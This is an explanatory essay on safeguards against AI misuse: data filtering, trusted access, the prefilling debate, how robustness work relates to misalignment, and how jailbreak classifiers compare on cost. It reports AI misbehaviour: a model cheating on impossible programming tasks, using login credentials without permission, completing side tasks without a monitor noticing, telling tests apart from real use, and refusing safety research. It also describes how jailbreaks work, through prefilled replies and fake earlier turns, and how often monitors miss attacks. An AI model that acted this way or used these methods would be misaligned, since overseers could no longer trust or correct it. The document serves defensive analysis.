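A developer can also train one model and remove part of it later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes techniques that concentrate dual-use knowledge in a small subset of a model's parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and give trusted users the complete model.

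Despite these results, Anthropic decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, according to an employee who works on its safeguards. Removing only the most directly relevant information had relatively little effect, and removing enough to make a real difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The company also expected the problem to get worse as models did more of their own research. It preferred classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

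A separate biology model would reduce the loss to science, because researchers could apply to use it. But the general model could still look things up, so the developer would need monitors on that model too, and would then have to work out how much the filtering adds.

### Trusted access and bans in practice

Developers have built much of the rest of the plan. OpenAI offers a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, which Buntz (2026) describes as "gated" in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. This resembles Greenblatt's separate endpoint, but OpenAI's ordinary models also have enough biological knowledge to require their own trusted-access scheme.

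OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the conditions for that scheme. Organisations must prove their identity, show that the applicant has authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must also name someone responsible for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them at any time.

These checks make it harder for a lone attacker to pose as a laboratory. They do less to stop an employee of a real laboratory from misusing the model, because OpenAI relies partly on the employer to notice. In the earlier calculation, identity checks reduce the number of attackers who can query the model, but monitors still have to catch the rest.

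OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a separate scheme for cybersecurity. A defender's requests can look just like an attacker's, so OpenAI checks users as well as requests, and gives users in the highest tiers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it fine-tuned for security work.

A criminal who cannot pass verification may try to take over the account of someone who did. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants go through a government ID check. OpenAI also gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to start using a physical security key. Safeguards still block trusted users' requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. OpenAI says its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

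For everyone else, OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to each account. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It also gives the monitors more context for these users, which helps them catch someone who spreads a harmful project over several conversations. This fits Greenblatt's reasoning, because many weak signals from one account can add up to good evidence.

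Some of OpenAI's other choices fit Greenblatt's approach less well. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it rerouted requests from accounts that it suspected of cyber misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that its software would notify users who were rerouted, and that the company planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. Notifications would tell honest programmers why the model had got worse, and request-level checks would make them less likely to lose access over one odd query. But both also give attackers the feedback that Greenblatt wanted to deny them, so a developer has to choose between explaining its decisions to customers and hiding them from attackers.

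Developers also look for misuse after it happens. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include "offline detection and threat disruption", which can find patterns that a monitor missed when it saw each exchange separately. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 allows the same kind of search. Besides closing an offender's account, a developer can ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post.

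The best available check on how well a developer detects misuse is to plant known attackers among its users, as Greenblatt proposed with his red teams, and count how many the system finds. The number of bans doesn't measure this, because the developer doesn't know how many attackers it missed, and those are likely to be the more skilled ones. The developer can then investigate real cases to learn which safeguard failed and whether other users were relying on the same technique.

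### What open weights do to the plan

Greenblatt said his plan does not help with open models. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without an account, so the developer cannot verify, monitor or ban them. He hoped developers would not openly release models that make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until society had strong defences against such weapons or other steps in making them had become hard enough.

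Only removing dangerous training data still works after release. OpenAI filtered the training data for an open model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to its model card (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the research group behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that developers are too secretive for outsiders to know how much of this filtering they do.

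Filtering also has to resist stronger attacks on an open model, because an attacker can fine-tune the model for as long as their budget allows and give it any documents they like. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second safeguard made their filtered models less likely to use dangerous information in a supplied passage. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

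Fine-tuning through an API can cause a similar problem, because customers may add knowledge that the monitors lack. Greenblatt suggested restricting fine-tuning of powerful models to large corporate customers, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), other researchers fine-tuned the model after its release on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest level of the ability that the filter was meant to prevent. The review concludes that filtering alone is not enough. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. Filtering may therefore have made misuse harder, even though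 it did not prevent it.

An attacker who needs 100 answers from a model behind an API risks getting caught with every question. If the attacker can download the model, they can ask the same question 1,000 times and discard the bad answers without the developer ever knowing.

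## The case for robustness work only as practice for later problems

A developer that could control misuse without robust models might still work on preventing jailbreaks, as practice for stopping a hostile model. On this view, what the developer learns matters much more than the attacks it prevents today.

One commenter took this position in a LessWrong discussion. Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, had asked readers what the company should do differently. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, replied with his proposal to switch off prefilling.

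### The exchange about prefilling

Sanders thought all the major developers, including Anthropic, might plausibly agree to drop prefilling. But the longer some of them held out, the more likely it was that everyone would give up and offer models in less safe configurations. He was open to the objection that prefilling adds little to the harm attackers can do by other means.

Enough readers voted against the proposal to remove prefilling that he asked them why. One commenter replied that the measure was not on the "cost-robustness pareto frontier", meaning that Anthropic could get the same robustness another way while giving up less. The commenter also argued that AI companies generally should not put jailbreak robustness ahead of other concerns "except as practice for future issues", and did not think that removing prefilling would be useful practice.

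Someone answering for Anthropic said the company allowed prefilling partly because it thought its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to it. Another participant doubted that they were, because Anthropic's public challenge to break the classifiers had allowed much less prefilled text than real attackers use.

The participants were also talking about two different features. Sanders mostly meant writing the opening words of a reply that the model then finishes. Others also meant letting developers supply complete earlier replies that the model never wrote, which OpenAI allowed too. When one commenter used this second feature to ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions about hazardous biology, the model declined only 1.5% of them, compared with 100% when the commenter tried something similar without the feature. However, Sanders's proposal would have left this second feature in place.

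### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic once recommended prefilling to its customers. It wrote in its guide that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance, and suggested using them to skip introductions, enforce a format or keep a fictional character consistent.

Anthropic removed prefilling from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) called prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gave customers a different reason, saying that newer models follow instructions well enough for most customers to manage without it.

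Both reasons may be true. Constitutional Classifiers cover only a few subjects, so prefilling could have been harmless on those subjects and still have helped people misuse Claude on others. Customers also had a substitute, a tool that forces replies into a set format, which had left beta testing a week earlier according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Prefilling had never worked with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons before it answers. Several later Claude models always reason first, so the feature was becoming harder to keep in any case.

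Some customers still had to rewrite their software. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no notice period and that replacing prefills throughout a large program takes time. ProAndMax then published a small tool that turns the prefilled words into an instruction to the model.

The commenter's first objection therefore became weaker as the drawbacks of removing prefilling shrank, though it may have been correct when they made it. Removing prefilling also helped less than Anthropic's description might suggest, because customers can still supply complete earlier replies, which leaves attackers another method. Anthropic considers this method less powerful but acknowledged that Opus 4.6 remained somewhat vulnerable to it.

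### Why a larger risk could come first

The commenter's second objection would apply even to a cheap and effective defence. It relies on four claims:

1. The worst risks from AI are existential, meaning that they threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. A misaligned model that escapes human control is the usual example.
2. A company has a limited amount of staff, compute and management attention, so work on jailbreaks takes some of it away from those risks.
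3. Some defences also get in the way of safety research, because researchers need to make models do things that ordinary users should not.
4. Extra robustness can therefore increase the total risk, even if it prevents real harm now.

The commenter believed the last of these claims applied to removing prefilling. They did not explain how the long-term harm would happen, but the second and third claims are the most likely explanations.

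The commenter also thought companies were applying a double standard. They estimated that a company would have to get cumulative existential risk below about 0.25% to keep its risks as low as most people would want. That would probably mean shutting down, which no leading company planned to do. The commenter therefore felt "indifferent and confused" about demanding that companies act responsibly over smaller harms, such as those costing $30 billion a year, especially if this made the larger risk worse.

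A rough calculation shows how much this argument depends on the size of the larger risk. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, $30 billion of harm is equivalent to 3,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, an extra 1-in-2.7-million chance of extinction also amounts to about 3,000 expected deaths. A defence that prevented all $30 billion of harm in a year would therefore be a mistake if it raised that year's risk of extinction by more than 1 in 2.7 million.

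Nobody can measure such a small effect on the risk of extinction. The calculation favours robustness just as strongly if a defence lowers that risk by the same amount, perhaps by preventing an engineered pandemic. The size of the risk is therefore not enough to support the argument, which also needs good reasons to believe that robustness work makes existential risk worse overall.

The double standard is also a weak reason to neglect smaller harms. A company that takes too much risk with humanity's future still has some duty to the people its customers might poison or rob. The commenter's better point was that a company cannot defend building dangerous models by saying this reduces overall risk, and then refuse to consider overall risk when someone proposes a safeguard.

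### Helpful-only models

The commenter went further and tentatively suggested that companies should publicly release helpful-only models, which are trained to help but not to refuse, alongside the ordinary versions. Anyone could then study a model's abilities without refusals getting in the way.

The commenter worried mainly that if people got used to having helpful-only models, companies might keep releasing them even after the models had become far too powerful. This worry about precedent is in tension with the commenter's dismissal of Sanders's proposal, since Sanders was also arguing from precedent. By the same reasoning, an agreement to remove prefilling could create a good expectation.

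The commenter also conceded that if companies should create much more benefit than harm, enough that they could buy insurance for their activities, they would probably need robust models or something similar once models became "somewhat more capable" of helping people make biological weapons. Even at the time, the commenter thought robustness combined with helpful-only access for researchers probably passed an ordinary cost-benefit test, compared with doing nothing to improve robustness.

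Models have improved a great deal since this discussion, which took place when people were still testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers now treat help with biological weapons as a reason to restrict their strongest models. The commenter's concession therefore applies to many more models than it did then, and the case for releasing helpful-only models to everyone is weaker.

Anthropic relies on helpful-only models for its own safety work. It tests them for dangerous abilities because an ordinary model might refuse a question it could answer. It also used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 to question Opus 4.6 in search of bad behaviour. Outside researchers who want to repeat that work need similar access.

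Outside researchers can get access to models without a public release. In the same discussion, one participant asked Anthropic to give more access to independent groups such as Redwood Research, Apollo and METR. Another wanted governments to build secure reading rooms where outside evaluators could examine new models without a company's permission.

Anthropic already offers something similar for other purposes. According to the November entries in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), organisations that pass one of its verification programmes, such as the one for cybersecurity, can use Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities and price as the public Fable 5.2. A version for people who study misalignment would come close to the arrangement the commenter thought worthwhile.

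### Methods that might carry over

Whether robustness work is good practice depends on what developers are supposed to learn from it, and the most obvious answer is technique. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post from the research group FAR.AI, argues that robust models would help with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. Developers often train a "student" model to produce answers that a "teacher" model rates highly. Because this training rewards any answer that fools the teacher, it puts the teacher under much the same pressure as an attacker would. A teacher that is harder to fool should therefore produce a better student.

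Reward hacking is a real problem. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 deliberately impossible programming tasks, the model cheated on 50% of them, and on 23% when the instructions told it not to. FAR.AI argued that robustness would help prevent reward hacking but did not test this. Its early experiments found instead that larger models became more robust if researchers had trained them on examples of attacks, but that size made little difference otherwise. This suggests that developers will have to work at robustness, whatever they want it for.

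Anthropic's testing of Opus 4.6 provides some evidence against easy transfer. In a small pilot, the model operated a computer with ordinary office programs. When working in a spreadsheet, it sometimes produced harmful material that it would rarely or never have provided in a text conversation. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in this setting, and it got similar results with Opus 4.5. If a model's good behaviour does not fully carry over from a chat window to a spreadsheet, developers should not expect the same training to protect them from a model with goals of its own.

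Monitors look more promising, because a monitor can assess a model's actions without identifying whether a user or the model itself is responsible. During internal testing, Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to monitor about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions while it wrote software for Anthropic staff, and found some reckless behaviour, such as using login credentials without permission. This monitoring is similar to a safety classifier's screening of customers' conversations and needs the same kind of robustness. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without a monitor detecting them.

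The same may be true of probes. Anthropic researchers found that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when given a particular signal. However, a participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the result would survive a serious attempt to defeat the probes. Developers that use probes against jailbreaks face such attempts constantly, and may learn how to build better probes.

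An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a machine-learning conference, is more sceptical about jailbreak research. Its author accepts that commercial systems have become harder to break, but attributes most of the improvement to the many components that companies place around their models. Nobody has solved the underlying problem of making a model behave well whatever the input. This is discouraging for someone who hopes to understand models better, but it matters less to someone who wants to contain a model they do not trust, because they would also rely on components outside the model.

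### Practice at testing and at making the case for safety

Robustness work might also make developers better at testing their systems. Anthropic uses one automated audit to look for both misuse and misalignment. An auditor model tries to draw out bad behaviour in about 770 described situations, three times each. Another model scores the results for both cooperation with harmful requests and signs that the tested model intends to sabotage its users.

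To test the audit, Anthropic trained some models to sabotage the company. The audit identified them, but only with help from a human reviewer. The scores alone did not reliably separate dangerous models from merely erratic ones.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of testing share tools. It is weaker evidence for the practice argument, because Anthropic may have learned as much about jailbreaks from its work on misalignment as it learned about misalignment from its work on jailbreaks. A company that wanted to be good at finding misaligned models could practise on them directly, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs.

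Developers also need practice at writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic wrote a report on its safeguards against misuse in 2025, and now writes reports on the risk that its most capable models will commit sabotage. Both kinds of report require the company to set out a threat, explain why its protections are adequate and accept criticism. For jailbreaks, a company can report how many people tried to break the system and how far they got. But to decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research to a dangerous degree, Anthropic relied mainly on its employees' impressions, because the model had roughly reached the point where the company's benchmark tasks could no longer rule this out.

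Jailbreaks also give companies practice at explaining risks to governments. Anthropic published its draft severity scale partly because developers and governments had no agreed terms for discussing a jailbreak. Officials who have to respond to a misaligned model will need shared terms even more.

### Getting used to the cost of safety

Perhaps the most valuable thing a company could learn is the habit of accepting a loss for the sake of safety. Even the removal of prefilling was practice in this sense, contrary to what the commenter thought. Anthropic took away a feature it had recommended, annoyed some customers and kept to its decision with later models.

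The loss was small, though, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to accept it. The more important test is whether the company will delay or cancel a profitable model because of a danger customers cannot see.

An earlier episode gives some reason for doubt. In 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections, which its own policy required for more dangerous models. Greenblatt pointed out that the company had relaxed the policy just over a week earlier. Its security no longer had to stop employees from stealing a model's weights if those employees had any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic described the change as minor, but Greenblatt was not sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access. He criticised the company for "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute".

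Anthropic was therefore introducing burdensome protections against jailbreaks at about the same time as it weakened a promise about theft. One episode cannot show how a company will behave in general, but this one suggests that accepting burdens in one area does not automatically make a company stricter in another.

### How a misaligned model differs from a hostile user

A misaligned model can cause harm without being tricked by a jailbreak, so training it to recognise and refuse harmful requests may do nothing to stop it from pursuing its own goals, especially if it only pretends to have learned from the training. A classifier or monitor is more likely to remain useful because it is separate from the model.

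Redwood Research has pointed out that researchers normally study robustness in a setting that is much easier for the attacker than the one a misaligned model would face. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. A user who can try 1,000 times without being banned has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. A model that the developer would shut down and investigate after one failed attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting its first attempt past the monitor. A monitor that fails as a defence against jailbreaks may therefore be good enough to catch a misaligned model.

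Other differences favour the model. It may have seen documents about the company's safeguards during training, and it may work inside the company's systems, where it can do more damage than a customer. A monitor that is a copy of the model may share its goals. The developer also cannot ban the model as it would a customer without losing the work the model does.

Misalignment is also harder to test for than jailbreaks. A person offered a reward for finding a jailbreak wants to succeed, so their failure is some evidence that the safeguards work. But a misaligned model may have a reason to behave well until the test is over. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use, even when it did not mention this. The company had to study the model's internal activations to estimate that a less suspicious model would have behaved only slightly worse. It would not have learned how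 to do this from experience with human attackers.

Practice is therefore most useful when it involves monitors, investigations and responses to real incidents, and much less useful when it involves teaching a model to refuse more reliably or removing a feature from an API. A developer that cares only about practice could also test many defences without imposing them on customers. The commenter cared less about deploying defences than about testing them. But a developer can learn some things only by deploying a defence, such as how many honest users a classifier blocks and how attackers adapt to it.

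### What robustness work displaces

The strength of the practice argument depends on what companies would otherwise do with the resources they spend on preventing jailbreaks. Anthropic's staff transfers in 2026 are mixed evidence on this. Its cyber safeguards drew people from various teams, while its later safety projects drew mainly on the teams that build and run its models. If a company assigns ten people to safeguards and nine come from product teams, other safety research loses at most one person.

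Defenders of robustness work can reply that it mostly needs different people from research on misaligned models. An expert in viruses or computer intrusion may have little to contribute to that research, and Anthropic has separate biology and cyber teams that assess what its models can do. Stopping misuse also protects Anthropic's income, so it can treat much of the cost as part of running a product. If it cut that spending, the money might go to marketing or a larger model instead of research on misaligned models.

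However, the separation is incomplete. At the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the assessments of biological and cyber risks as well as those of autonomous AI research. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy then made the final decision. Engineers who can build a fast classifier could also build monitors for misaligned agents. Even with separate budgets, all these people have limited time.

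The same applies to compute. A company can pass the cost of a classifier on to its customers, so a 5% overhead need not come out of the research budget. But when chips are scarce, those used to check customers' conversations are not available for experiments. Classifiers that use less compute reduce this conflict, which makes work on efficiency more attractive than running the same defence on more traffic.

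Refusals can also block safety research directly. Earlier Claude models sometimes declined to help with it, and the UK AI Security Institute encountered these refusals especially often. Anthropic said they had not significantly hindered its own research, and it found a substantial improvement in Opus 4.6. Outside researchers may be hindered more because they cannot switch to an internal model that refuses less.

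The company's records may not reveal the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging customers for certain refusals in three categories, because it had measured few false positives in them. One category is called "frontier_llm", which suggests it covers requests about building advanced language models. Safety researchers might well make such requests, but there are very few safety researchers. If they made one in every 10,000 harmless requests, a classifier could block everything they sent and still wrongly refuse only 0.01% of harmless requests.

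The loss of prefilling was probably a smaller obstacle. Anthropic kept the feature for its own auditor, used it mainly to get models to describe themselves, and considered the benefit "modest." Outside researchers lost prefilling when the public did. Anthropic could restore it for verified researchers at little risk.

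## What defences cost, and which ones are dominated

Robustness work takes more away from other goals when the defences cost more. Anthropic has published detailed figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, and the second costs so much less to run that an argument about priorities based on the 2025 figures would now be out of date.

### How Anthropic built the first classifiers

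The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what content to block and what to allow. For example, the version for chemical weapons blocks help with producing restricted chemicals but allows questions about common medicines and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues considered the list of allowed content essential for keeping false refusals down.

The researchers used the list to produce training data. A helpful-only model wrote requests in each category and answered them. Software translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary requests look like. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining the classifiers.

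The input classifier reads the user's message. After every token of the answer, the output classifier updates its estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if that score passes a threshold. In a test of 10,000 attacks, 1.17% of the answers had already revealed something harmful by the time the classifier stopped them.

### What the 2025 figures measured

Anthropic's best-known results come from automated tests with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. According to Anthropic's 2025 post, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The same version of the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

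The main human test was of a different system, a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack. It offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would make the prototype answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to sell. Anthropic later held a public demo that covered only chemical weapons. After about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, one participant found a universal jailbreak. Attacking the demo was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was good enough.

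Anthropic reported that the increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The figure also applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%.

The compute overhead estimate uses Anthropic's API prices. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so input made up 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed. The overhead therefore depends heavily on how much text users paste in. It also depends on the price of the main model. The same classifiers would add less than 5% to the cost of a model five times as expensive.

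Instead of training a classifier, a developer could ask an ordinary model to judge each exchange. Sharma and colleagues tried this with no examples, with 32 examples, and with an instruction to reason before deciding. All three versions let through more attacks than the trained classifiers, refused more harmless requests and used more compute. The trained classifiers therefore dominate them on these measures, though a small company might still choose one of the three because it needs no training.

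### How the second generation reduced the cost

Because the original classifiers judged the prompt and the reply separately, attackers learned to make each look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues responded in January 2026 with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with its prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the previous system, because a larger model now read the replies.

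They then put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes the most suspicious 10% or so to the larger one, an arrangement called a cascade. It can be set to flag too many exchanges, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger classifier but reads ten times as many, so it accounts for about 77% of the total compute. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. More than half of this reduction came from updating the larger classifier, which by itself cut compute by a factor of three.

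The final change was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes a long list of internal activations for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

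Cunningham and colleagues had to train the probe carefully to make it useful. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal. They also gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, because some harmful answers begin innocently and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling those openings harmless.

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores in almost equal parts, which works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% on traffic to its Claude Opus 4.0 model.

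### Which systems are on the frontier

To compare these systems, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them. Participants tried to find one technique that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a technique got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours.

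| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 380 |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 360 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 500 |

In the compute column, 3.5 means 3.5% of the compute used by the last-generation classifiers, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. Those classifiers are a reimplementation of the 2025 design rather than the exact system that Sharma and colleagues tested.

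The exchange classifier used more compute than the last generation, so it did not dominate that generation. The cascade dominates both because it is better in every column. The production system uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute and had a lower vulnerability rate, but it refuses 140 more requests per million, so it and the cascade are both on the frontier.

A developer can choose between the two systems by putting a price on refusals. If the production system adds 1% to the cost of running the model, the cascade would add about 8%. On a service that costs $10,000 per million requests, the production system would therefore save about $700 per million requests but refuse 140 more of them. Even if the two systems are equally robust, the production system is the better choice unless each extra refusal costs the developer more than about $5.

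Anthropic advertised the new system as an 87% drop in refusals, which compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-point rise from 2025. The new system refuses about 32% less often than the last-generation system in the table and 39% more often than the cascade. The rates in the table also include any correct refusals of real attackers, so they overstate false refusals.

### How much the ranking could change

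The differences in compute are large enough to trust, but the differences in robustness are estimated from very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the production system were only as robust as the last generation, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as robust as the cascade, that chance would be almost 50%.

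Finding one more vulnerability could also have changed the order. A second in the production system would have raised its rate to 0.0101, above the cascade's. A sixth in the cascade would have made the cascade look less robust than the exchange classifier, which would then have returned to the frontier.

The test also changed between systems. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably made the testers better. But Anthropic also stopped deducting testers' queries from a limited credit, which may have encouraged careless attempts and so reduced the number of discoveries per thousand queries. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues thought this mattered little for the first two systems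 because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The table omits some successful attacks. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. The cascade's five vulnerabilities therefore reflect only its performance against bounty participants.

Each row also depends on the choice of threshold. If Anthropic made the production system refuse less often, that system might dominate the cascade, or it might let through more attacks. The table does not show which, because it gives only one setting for each system.

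In their study of models that read images, Zhang and colleagues varied the thresholds and found that this moved defences along the frontier between attack success and false refusals, but not beyond it. Only four of the 16 configurations they tested on one model were on the frontier. When they lowered the maximum acceptable rate of false refusals from 40% to 35%, the lowest available attack success rate rose from 49% to 66%. Raising the maximum from 40% to 80% did not reduce attack success, so a developer already accepting 40% would have no safety reason to accept more.

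### Refusal training and longer reasoning

Refusal training adds almost no running cost, so no other defence dominates it, even when it adds little robustness. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from their human red-teaming on several versions of Claude. The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts and the refusal-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

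More aggressive training can stop more attacks, but it often makes the model much less useful. *ASGuard* (2025) reports that a method called Circuit Breaker reduced attack success on Llama 3.1 to 0%, but the model refused so many harmless requests that its usefulness score fell to 30.6. The paper's own method, which adjusts a model's internal activations against particular jailbreaks, reduced attack success by 34 percentage points and kept a score of 71.8. Some kinds of refusal training also reduced attack success to 0%, but the model then either refused nearly everything or became much worse at general knowledge questions.

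Developers can also let the main model reason for longer before it answers. Sharma and colleagues thought this promising, citing work by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, but warned that it adds latency and may take a lot of compute. If the model wrote 50% more to check each request, output would cost 50% more, so this is a poor substitute for a probe if robustness is the only benefit. But many developers already pay for long reasoning because it improves answers, and for them any robustness it adds comes at no extra cost.

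Developers can also add reasoning to the guard model, a separate safety classifier. The survey *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) compares open guards on a small Llama model. Without a guard, about 24% of attacks succeeded. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving its verdict, did best when it checked the user's input, reducing this to 13.5%. WildGuard, which gives its verdict directly, reached 14.3% with far less delay, though it refused more harmless requests. A developer who chose GuardReasoner over WildGuard would have a much slower service and stop fewer than one more attack in 100.

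### Open guard models

Companies without Anthropic's resources can download a guard. Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, against 19 kinds of attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Their framework is unrelated to Anthropic's cascade. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the guarded model's answers to a reference model's. The table shows some of their results.

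| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Loss of usefulness | Guard size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard on inputs | 54.0% | 0.8% | 0.09 |
| WildGuard on inputs | 79.9% | 9.6% | 7 |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard on inputs | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 |
| Llama Guard on outputs | 67.0% | 4.1% | 8 |
| WildGuard on outputs | 70.8% | 6.8% | 7 |
| GuardReasoner on outputs | 67.2% | 8.3% | 8 |

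In the table, WildGuard dominates GuardReasoner because it stops more attacks when it reads outputs, reduces usefulness less and is smaller. Adding the tiny Prompt Guard to WildGuard stops noticeably more attacks with no measurable further loss of usefulness, so almost anyone who runs WildGuard on inputs should add it.

Luo and Han recommend this pair for developers with limited memory. For developers who care most about usefulness, they recommend four guards that together reduce attack success by 94.6% and add 0.48 seconds to each response. Their most secure combination also includes another guard and a step that modifies the user's prompt. It stops 97.4% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, but adds 2.16 seconds.

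All three combinations were on the frontier in the main experiment, but they ranked differently on a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. There the "security" combination stopped more attacks than the "usefulness" one, refused fewer harmless requests and gave better answers. The "usefulness" combination stayed on the frontier only because it had a shorter delay and smaller guards. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison on its own model before copying the recommendation.

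The same kind of choice arises for AI systems that control robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares six guards on two such systems and reports a consistent trade-off between stopping attacks, remaining useful and running efficiently.

### Why these results cannot share one chart

Anthropic's classifiers and the open guards can't be fairly plotted on one chart because their numbers measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another, which more data would not make a fair comparison. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately.

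The number of attempts alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Luo and Han count a harmful request as successful if any attempt works, and they allow more attempts for some kinds of attack than for others. They also sent the same harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to an old open model called Vicuna. With 5 attempts each, 58% of the requests succeeded. This rose to 83% with 15 attempts, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80.

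Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attacks, even within one paper. The refusal-trained Claude model let through 86% of attacks in Sharma and colleagues' automated test but only 14% in their replay of human attempts. The automated test left out prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model. In the replay, the helpful-only model answered 16%, probably because many participants had changed the questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

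Researchers then have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. The 2025 guard survey required the highest score on a five-point scale, while Anthropic's human tests required half the detail of an unguarded answer. Automatic judges also miss some successful jailbreaks, which makes a model look more robust than it is. People who checked the judge used for *AI Security Leaderboard* found it had missed 21 of 85 successful jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

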